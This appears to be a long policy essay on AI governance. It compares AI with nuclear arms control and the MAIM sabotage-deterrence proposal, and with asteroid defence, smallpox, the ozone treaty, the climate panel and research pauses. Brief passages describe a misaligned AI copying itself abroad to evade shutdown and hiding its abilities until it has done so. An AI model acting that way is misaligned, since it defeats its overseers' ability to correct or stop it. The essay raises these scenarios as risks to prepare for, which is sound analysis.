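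Better algorithms are a serious problem for monitoring AI by counting chips. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium-235 or plutonium for a given design of bomb, and engineering can reduce it only so far. No such minimum is known for AI. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips, and inspectors monitor every site with at least that many. If better algorithms halve the number needed each year, 6,250 chips would be enough after four years, and inspectors would not be monitoring sites that small. They could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor many more ordinary businesses.

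AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because models can be copied. Every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can limit the number of bombs by controlling the material. Training a powerful model takes many chips, which limits who can do it, but once the weights leak, people can run copies on far fewer.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted AI work from forbidden work. Most nuclear power stations use uranium with only a few per cent of uranium-235, far less than a bomb requires, so inspectors can learn a lot about the uranium's purpose by testing a sample. But the same computer chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Inspectors would need to see some of the software to tell which, and companies and armies want to keep that software secret.

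The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, because their governments have agreed to let it in. For inspection, then, it matters less than critics often suggest that companies build AI while governments built the first bombs. Private ownership is a greater obstacle earlier, when a government has to decide whether to restrict an industry that brings in money and votes.

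Control of chips, like past control of uranium, might work only for a time. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This hampered the Soviet Union, but low-grade ore was too common for the monopoly to last. Control of chips could work for several years, until other countries learned to make their own or developers needed fewer.

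### Deterrence by sabotage

In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Neither side could gain by striking first, so neither had to rush to attack. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack.

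Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version of mutual assured destruction for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not try. The sabotage might begin with spying and hidden interference in a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and, in the worst case, missile strikes. They think the great powers are already in this situation but need to make it more stable.

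MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it relies on attacking first, whereas mutual assured destruction relied on retaliation after an attack. The political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026 for the research organisation RAND, says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the difference, but reply that the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid and that their case is based on the features of AI itself. The peace between nuclear powers during the Cold War is therefore not evidence that MAIM would work.

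The size of the penalty makes a large difference to deterrence. Suppose superintelligence is worth V to a state, its project has a probability s of escaping sabotage, and a sabotaged state loses K compared with never having tried. Leaving aside the risk of losing control, the threat deters the state only if

s < K/(V + K).

If V is 10 and K is 1,000, because the penalty is nuclear retaliation, the threat works even when the state has a 98% chance of escaping the penalty. If K is only 1, because the state mostly loses money it spent on the project, the threat fails once that chance exceeds about 9%. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made a similar objection. They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try.

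Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even if it failed to deter. A state protecting its project would have to spend time and money on defences, and would reveal its intentions. They also suggest tying the threats to the riskiest methods, so that developers choose safer ones. This is a reasonable case for MAIM as a way to delay a project, which is a weaker effect than deterrence.

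The proposal depends on four conditions.

Each state has to see what its rivals are doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a spy would need only a flaw in an AI company's phones or messaging software to see inside it. However, satellite images of a data centre don't show how capable its models have become. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another.

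States also need a red line that both sides recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that this might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has shut down the US power grid.

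The power grid is an easier case, because everyone would notice if it failed. AI agents already do part of the work of building AI, and their share can grow a little at a time, so a state could approach full automation without ever taking a step that looked like a reason for war.

Sabotage must also be effective. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a very large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Mazarr and two colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Both claims may be true, because disrupting one training run at a known site is much easier than stopping a whole country's AI industry. But a country that loses one run can start another elsewhere.

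Lastly, the two sides must keep the conflict from growing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities, agreeing on the stages of escalation in advance, and using inspections to avoid attacks on harmless projects. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their plan. That is a fair reply to advocates of an unrestricted race, but not to advocates of a verified agreement without threats of attack.

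Past sabotage of nuclear programmes is a closer precedent for AI than mutual assured destruction. The Allies repeatedly damaged the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment equipment. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. These cases show that sabotage is possible and that governments seriously consider it. But none of the three targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China now can.

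In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the argument is to hold if the United States is the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. The figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show that an argument can be unlikely to hold even when each step is plausible. James Fearon, also writing for Perry World House, thinks AGI would not end countries' vulnerability to one another's nuclear weapons. If China's leaders agreed with him, the 70% would be too high.

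Delaney also notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work has a reason to oppose the very best computer security at AI companies, because rival states need to be able to see inside projects and interfere with them. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect model weights from terrorists. A company might keep out terrorists while remaining open to Chinese or American intelligence, but that would be hard to do, and whatever a foreign government steals may leak again.

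Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up in AI and strengthens its defences against accidents and misuse. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that neither side would gain complete dominance at any single moment. If he is wrong and progress is sudden, the two governments may not keep their promises. He also advises hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make it harder for inspectors to count chips, so governments may have to choose between protecting their AI projects from attack and making them easy to inspect.

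### A bomb has no goals of its own

Deterrence influences the people who decide whether to build or use a weapon. It addresses most of the danger from nuclear weapons, because a bomb has no goals of its own and does nothing until someone launches it or an accident sets it off. It may address less of the danger from AI, because a misaligned system might act against the wishes of every government, including the one that built it.

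MAIM could still reduce the risk of losing control. If the threat of sabotage delayed superintelligence, researchers would have more time to work on safety. The threat might even stop a reckless government that believed its project was safe, since rivals could attack the project anyway. But the threat does nothing to make a system safe, and bombing a data centre doesn't help if the system has already copied itself to computers in other countries. A system able to plan might also learn of the threat and hide its abilities until it had made such copies.

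One feared nuclear danger, that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, did not depend on anyone deciding to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and they want AI developers to stay close to this limit. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times higher.

The limit is a good example of caution, but AI developers can't yet apply it in the same way. The physicists had equations for how a burning atmosphere would gain and lose heat, while nobody has equations for what a superintelligence would want. One successful test also showed that similar bombs wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, whereas the safety of one AI model is little evidence that the next, more capable one will be safe. Nuclear history is much more useful for understanding governments that compete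 to build a dangerous technology than for learning how to keep control of a technology that can act for itself.

| Inference from nuclear history | What caused it | Is the cause present for AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists can't keep a major discovery secret for long | The next steps were easy, and one refusal was enough | Yes | Holds |
| Spies will shorten a leader's advantage | Determined spying and sympathetic insiders | Probably, and stolen weights are usable at once | Holds |
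| A warning may speed up a race | Fear of a rival and poor information about it | Yes | Holds |
| Rivals will reject a treaty that favours the leader | The weaker side had to reveal its secrets first | Yes, though the gap is smaller | Holds |
| Any plan for international control will fail | Several causes in a single negotiation | Only some of them | Fails |
| Rivals can agree to keep the technology from others | Both feared its spread and could stop much of it | They share the fear, but many models are public | Holds in part |
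| Rivals will accept limits on their own progress | Extra weapons added little | No clear limit to AI's value | Fails |
| Inspectors can track the key material | It is scarce, measurable and necessary in a fixed minimum amount | Chips are scarce for now, with no known minimum | Holds in part |
| Controlling the material controls the finished product | Every bomb needs its own material | No, because people can copy weights | Fails |
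| Sabotage can delay a dangerous project | A few vulnerable sites, in countries without nuclear weapons | Large data centres are vulnerable, but the rivals are nuclear-armed | Holds in part |
| Mutual threats will keep the peace | Each side could retaliate after an attack | No, because sabotage has to come first | Fails |
| Deterring governments removes most of the danger | A bomb has no goals | No, if AI is misaligned | Fails |

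## What can pandemics, climate change, ozone loss and asteroids teach about AI?

Countries have wiped out smallpox and almost stopped making the gases that destroy the ozone layer, but greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising. The economist Scott Barrett attributes much of this difference to whose efforts provide the protection. Global reach alone can't explain it, because all three dangers were worldwide.

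### Why countries leave protection to others

Economists call protection from a global danger a public good, because one country can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and whoever provides it can't exclude anyone. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, gives the example of a lighthouse, which warns every passing ship. Shipowners benefit equally whether or not they paid for it, so each is tempted to free ride, or leave others to pay.

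Suppose ten countries can each spend $5 billion on a project worth $2 billion to each of the ten. A country that pays gets back only $2 billion from its own spending, so it does better by not paying, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten pay, each gets $20 billion in benefits for its $5 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Within a country, the government can solve the problem by taxing everyone. Barrett points out in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a short essay from around the 2007 Bali climate talks, that no government can do this for the world.

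Some public goods are much easier to provide than others. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces Barrett's types of public goods and applies them to AI. The table shows four of these types.

| Type | What protection depends on | Examples | Is enforcement usually hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most effective country or group | Asteroid defence | No |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes |
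| Aggregate effort | The total of all countries' efforts | Protecting the ozone layer and the climate | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons, bans on some biological research | Yes |

Barrett's fifth type is coordination on a common standard, such as one for measuring time, which countries have little reason to break. According to the Richmond Fed, the economist Jack Hirshleifer had proposed similar categories in the early 1980s.

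### Asteroid defence needs only one capable country

Barrett imagines that astronomers discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. He is confident that someone would pay to deflect it, because a rich country would gain far more than the mission cost, even if it paid alone. Anomaly (2009) is less confident in *Why Cooperate?*, another review of Barrett's book. He expects countries to spend too little on such projects, because each leader would rather another capable country paid.

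Asteroid surveys give each of them some support. The United States has paid for most of the search on everyone's behalf, and by 2010 NASA had met its goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, according to I-Connect007's *NASA Approves Asteroid Hunting Space Telescope to Continue Development*. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres, any of which could destroy a city, by 2020. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* reports that 43% have been found so far and that finishing would take another 30 years at the current rate. A space telescope designed to speed up the search will launch in September 2027 at the earliest, according to NASA (2026).

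In a 2022 book chapter, Seth Baum and three co-authors compared AI with asteroids, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and global warming. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, says the history of asteroid policy shows that governments can learn to take a risk seriously despite a high "giggle factor". Politicians once found asteroid risk funny, and visible events probably helped them take it seriously. Astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and in 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people.

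In September 2022 NASA tested an asteroid defence by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour, making it the first object in the solar system whose path people had changed, as ESA's *The Incredible Adventures of the Hera mission* (2026) notes. The European probe Hera has now arrived to study the result, and *Hera probe gets good luck at asteroid system hit by DART* (Lea, 2026) reported its first close look in November.

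Astronomers also used their warning system for the first time. On 27 January 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the UN's space office, under a procedure more than a decade old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* calls it the most dangerous asteroid found in 20 years. The estimate rose above 3% (Parolari, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*, 2026) before further observations ruled out an impact. A 4.3% chance of it hitting the Moon remained until February 2026, when the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again. NASA (2026) now expects it to miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres.

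AI developers and governments could copy the warning procedure. The astronomers had agreed in advance what probability would trigger a notice and who would receive it, so they didn't have to argue about either while the estimate was rising. For AI, the trigger would have to be something measurable, such as a model copying itself to outside computers during a test. DART tested a defence on a harmless asteroid. Companies could likewise rehearse shutting down a runaway agent while their agents are still weak.

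The hope that one country will protect everyone is much harder to apply to AI than to asteroids. Nobody makes money from asteroids or gains power by letting one hit the Earth, so a deflection mission has few opponents. A successful mission also removes the danger for all countries at once, whereas a company that builds a safe AI system does not make its competitors' systems safe.

### Disease eradication depends on the weakest participant

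When the worldwide campaign against smallpox began, the disease was killing more than a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries had a selfish reason to help, because the vaccine was costly and sometimes dangerous, and they could stop using it only when the virus had disappeared everywhere. Doctors had an effective vaccine, the symptoms were easy to see, and the virus had no animal host. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign in the middle of the Cold War.

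Eradicating smallpox still depended on every country. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and health workers had to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people he had met. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox if it started today, and he blames polio's survival on unstable areas such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

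Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox, caught it from a laboratory in 1978. She was a medical photographer at a university in Birmingham, England, and worked on the floor above the laboratory, which kept the virus. Today two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the only known stocks, so protection depends on the less secure of the two.

Theft of AI models is a similar problem. If ten companies have a dangerous model and nine guard it perfectly, a thief will go to the tenth. A leading company or country therefore has a selfish reason to help weaker ones with security, just as rich countries had a reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. Smallpox eradication is otherwise a poor guide, because no one wanted to keep the disease in circulation, while many people want to keep powerful AI models. Countries could also stop vaccinating once smallpox was gone,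 but companies will have to guard dangerous models for as long as the models exist.

Covid-19 gave governments a recent reason to cooperate against disease, but they have still not finished their main response, the Pandemic Agreement. According to the WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted this legally binding agreement on 20 May 2025. Countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, they would quickly share samples and genetic sequences and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

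In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes how proposals from the European Union and a group of African countries differ over where to keep samples and data and when drug companies should owe something in return. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported in September that one of the agreement's architects was worried about delay. In November governments reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

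An AI treaty could stall in the same way. A country that reports a dangerous incident or admits inspectors gives away valuable information and will want something in return. Negotiators who postpone that bargain may end up with a treaty that nobody can sign. But AI's benefits will be harder to share than a vaccine's, because giving more governments access to a very powerful model might increase the danger, whereas giving a poor country more vaccine makes everyone safer.

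### Why did the ozone treaty work better than the climate treaties?

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer, and in 1985 British researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it, and CFC production had ended worldwide by 2010, as *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* recounts. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully in the 2060s.

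The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, did much less. It limited emissions in only 38 rich countries, so more than 150 others could free ride. The United States never ratified it, and by the 2007 Bali talks Canada's emissions were over 30% above its limit, but Canada faced no effective penalty. The 2015 Paris Agreement covers almost every country but lets each choose its own target. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* (2021) notes that emissions had risen despite all the climate conferences.

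CFCs were easier to give up than fossil fuels because chemical companies could make fairly cheap substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive and affected almost every part of the economy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the harm from CFCs was easy to explain and that for most countries the benefits of acting outweighed the costs. Influential countries had reason to act even on their own. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had opposed regulation, but in 1986 it supported international limits, which would create a market for its substitutes. By contrast, Anomaly suspects that pressure from energy companies helps explain why the United States and Australia resisted the Kyoto Protocol.

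Trade rules also helped. The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, so each new member made it more costly to stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model this kind of pressure. In a simplified version, a country saves G by staying outside the treaty, and trade with each other country is worth t. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If k of the n other countries have joined, joining is the better choice when

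k > n/2 + G/(2t).

With 100 other countries, a t of 1 and a G of 20, the tipping point is 60. Once more than 60 have joined, every remaining country does better by joining. If G is 100 or more, there is no tipping point, and even the last country outside the treaty does at least as well by staying out. Cheap substitutes kept G low for CFCs. G is much higher for fossil fuels, so a climate treaty would need to put far more trade at stake. Barrett and Dannenberg note that no climate agreement up to 2019 had included a link to trade.

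They also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups of players voted on whether to link trade to a public good. Groups tried the link less often when it required enough votes to reach the tipping point than when a single vote was enough, but they succeeded more often and earned more overall. This suggests that a treaty with trade penalties should take effect only once enough countries have joined.

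The countries that make advanced AI chips could try something similar by refusing to sell them to any country outside a safety agreement. For a country that mainly wants to use AI, G would be small and the chips would be worth a lot, so the threat might work well. It would be much weaker against a government that expects superintelligence to make it the dominant power, because G might exceed the value of all the trade it could lose.

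The ozone treaty's flexibility is easier to copy. Its first version required countries only to halve their use of CFCs, and they tightened it repeatedly as the evidence and the substitutes improved. In *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, which applies the treaty's lessons to drug-resistant infections, Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024) attribute its success to the principles of flexibility, equity and accountability. An AI agreement could also begin with modest limits and a procedure for tightening them. It would have to move much faster than the CFC phase-out, which took 23 years.

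New chemicals replaced CFCs, but it is less clear what could replace superintelligence. Narrow AI is the obvious candidate, and a company that sold it could profit from a ban on more dangerous systems, as DuPont hoped to profit from limits on CFCs. But narrow systems would not satisfy someone who wants superintelligence because it would outperform everything else.

In laboratory games used to study climate policy, people cooperate well to avoid a disaster if they know exactly where it begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) suggests that this works only when uncertainty about the threshold is reduced to somewhere between 10% and 30% of its value. Even players who received a precise warning tended not to contribute the full $132 that would have made their group safe. AI researchers don't know within a factor of ten how capable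 a system must be before people could lose control of it. Fear of crossing that threshold is therefore unlikely to produce cooperation unless governments agree on a limit well short of it.

### Could a panel like the climate panel assess AI?

Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Volunteer scientists from many countries review published research for the panel, which does none of its own, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The process is slow and lets governments press for weaker wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. The panel's first report, in 1990, informed the negotiations for the UN climate convention of 1992.

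AI now has two bodies of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers, but the scientists control the text. The UN General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and are to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend particular policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the United States' objection.

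The speed of AI progress is the clearest reason not to copy the IPCC exactly. IPCC assessments take five to seven years. If the tasks that AI agents can complete keep doubling in length every seven months, then a year after a report is published, agents will handle tasks more than three times as long as those it describes. After six years, the tasks would be about 1,200 times as long. The delay from line-by-line approval would therefore do far more harm in AI than in climate science, so shorter, more frequent reports make better sense.

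Scientists also have less access to the evidence about AI. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but only a company's staff and the people it invites can study its unreleased models. Neither AI body can compel a company to give access.

Even a perfect panel might change little. The IPCC helped settle whether people were warming the planet, but emissions rose for decades after its first report, because agreement about the cause did not remove the incentive to free ride. Scientific agreement does not guarantee political support either. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. The two-state game suggests that a panel on AI could still help in one way. If the less worried rival determines whether there is a race, a shared and trusted estimate of the danger might prevent one.

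### When have scientists held back from dangerous research?

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous, and laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with safety measures matched to each experiment's risk, but to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the conclusions into rules for the research it funded.

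The pause was short, and its supporters were among the few people able to do the experiments. Governments provided most of the funding and could withdraw it, and hardly any companies had invested in the technology yet.

AI researchers tried something similar in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading company announced a pause. Private investors were funding the work, and a company that stopped would have fallen behind its competitors. Asilomar shows that scientists can restrain their own research, but the conditions that made it succeed are largely missing in AI. The comparison would have been closer when AI was mainly a university subject.

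"Gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, has been harder to restrain. In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They argued that the work would help people recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that terrorists would use the published methods. A US advisory board recommended that journals leave out key details, then changed its mind, and the journals published both papers in 2012.

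Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause that year and ended it after about twelve months. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, allowed them again in 2017 after a special review, and in May 2025 ordered a new halt to the most dangerous ones. Much of the argument has been about which experiments the rules should cover, because a rule that is too broad would stop ordinary vaccine research and one that is too narrow would miss dangerous experiments.

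Any AI rule about "dangerous capabilities" will face the same difficulty, since the skills that make a model useful to a virologist also make it useful to an attacker. Control through public funding is much less useful for AI, because companies pay for most of the leading work. It had limits in biology too, because a US funding rule could not bind a laboratory that used only foreign or private money.

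The historian Bess (2022) argues in *Planet in Peril* that efforts to restrain fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology and AI have all failed for the same reason: each country or company fears being at the mercy of whoever builds the technology first. This is too sweeping, because Asilomar and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did achieve some restraint, though the participants gave up fairly little. Bess proposes building stronger global institutions step by step over the next century, which may suit climate change better than a technology that changes every few months.

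### Is the severity of a risk enough to produce action?

Baum and his co-authors drew four lessons from their comparison:

1. The extreme severity of a global risk may not be enough to make people act.
2. People's incentives and their cultural and intellectual outlook affect how they see a risk, perhaps especially when its size is uncertain.
3. Success often depends on support from people who stand to lose from the solution.
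4. Wider social and political conditions strongly affect both the risks and the efforts to reduce them.

The first lesson matters most for AI because much of the argument for restraint consists of showing how bad a catastrophe would be. Ozone loss and climate change both support the lesson. Ozone loss threatened people with skin cancer and led to a treaty that every country obeyed well enough for it to succeed. Climate change could do far more harm but has led to voluntary targets. The results followed the cost of acting much more closely than the size of the danger.

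DuPont's change of position fits the third lesson. AI companies have so far been unusual in that several of their leaders have warned the public about their own product, which the oil industry mostly did not do. But a warning requires little sacrifice, so the comparison with oil will be more informative if a law ever requires an AI company to give up a profitable model.

These lessons come from a handful of cases, selected from risks that resemble AI in some respect. Severity has also mattered in some cases. Without the risk of extinction, few governments would pay astronomers to look for kilometre-wide asteroids, which hit Earth less than once every hundred thousand years. Severity seems to be enough to prompt action when acting is cheap and hurts no one powerful.

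### Which type of problem is AI?

Grace divides AI safety into problems of different types. She classes the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe as a single best effort problem, like asteroid defence, because at least one country would probably find it worth solving. Preventing a race and preventing one group from seizing the benefits both require mutual restraint. Her analysis assumes that governments lead AI development, which was not true in 2016 and is still mostly not true. Companies have the same incentive to race, but a government can regulate its own companies, so restraint within one country should be easier than she suggests.

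Her classification of technical safety needs a qualification. One team can discover and publish a method that makes AI safe, but the method protects people only if every developer of dangerous systems uses it. Developers will adopt a method that is free and improves their products, but if it makes a model slower or weaker, each has a reason to leave it out, and the problem becomes one of restraint again.

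| Task | Whose effort matters | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering how to make AI safe | The best researchers | Asteroid deflection |
| Keeping dangerous models from thieves | The least secure developer | Smallpox samples in laboratories |
| Strengthening defences against misuse | Mostly the total, but attackers look for the weakest | Vaccination |
| Not building an unsafe superintelligence | Every developer able to build one | Gain-of-function research |

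The last task is the hardest, since one failure could undo success in the other three.

### What if only one developer in ten goes ahead?

In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several well-meaning groups each have to judge whether a project is safe, and any of them can carry it out alone. Some will overestimate its safety and others will underestimate it. The group that goes ahead will tend to be the one that overestimates its safety the most. The project may therefore happen even if the groups, on average, correctly judge it unsafe.

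If each of ten groups independently has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten make such a decision three times, the chance rises to 79%. With three groups deciding once, it is 14%. Limiting the number of capable developers, for example by controlling chips, therefore reduces the danger even if none of them becomes more careful.

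Requiring developers to consult one another can help a great deal. If a project could go ahead only when at least two of the ten groups judged it safe, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 40% to about 9%. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a similar "principle of conformity", under which a group should give weight to the fact that others in the same position have chosen not to act. Requiring all ten to agree would be safer still, but one overly cautious group could then block a safe and valuable project.

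The 40% figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently. But AI developers read the same research, hire from one another and often use similar tests, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same ones, the chance of a wrong decision would be 5% however many developers there were, and consulting one another would not reduce it. The real figure probably lies between 5% and 40%. Competition could push it up, because a developer that expects someone else to go ahead has less reason to wait. Not every wrong decision would end in catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe is lower than the chance of a wrong decision.

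### Could one safe developer or strong defences be enough?

Some people think the last task could become a single best effort too. If the first superintelligence gave its makers a large and lasting lead, they could use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Afflictor's *Human Redundancy May Follow The Creation Of Copyable Human Capital* quotes a Global Challenges report as saying that the case for global cooperation is less clear if the first group to build AI gains a strong advantage. That group's decisions would then matter more than relations between countries.

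On this view, people who care about safety should help the most careful developer to win. As with Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead, the developer's lead might be too small or might never be used to improve safety. The rest of the world would also have to trust the winner with more power than any government has ever held. If no developer gains such a lead, it will matter again whether all of them show restraint.

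Strong defences could protect people without anyone dominating the world. In the example with ten groups, if defences stop nine out of ten dangerous projects before they do serious harm, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 40% to about 5%. Defences also partly avoid the free-rider problem, because a country that secures its own hospitals and power grid gets much of the benefit itself. Strengthening such systems and checking orders for synthetic DNA, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, is therefore easier than carrying out a worldwide pause.

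This approach is most convincing for misuse and for AI agents not much more capable than the defenders' own systems. People can test defences against these threats now and improve them after each failure. A superintelligence might find a way around defences that had stopped every weaker system. Defenders may also have no harmless superintelligence to practise on, whereas NASA could practise deflecting an asteroid on Dimorphos, which posed no threat to Earth.
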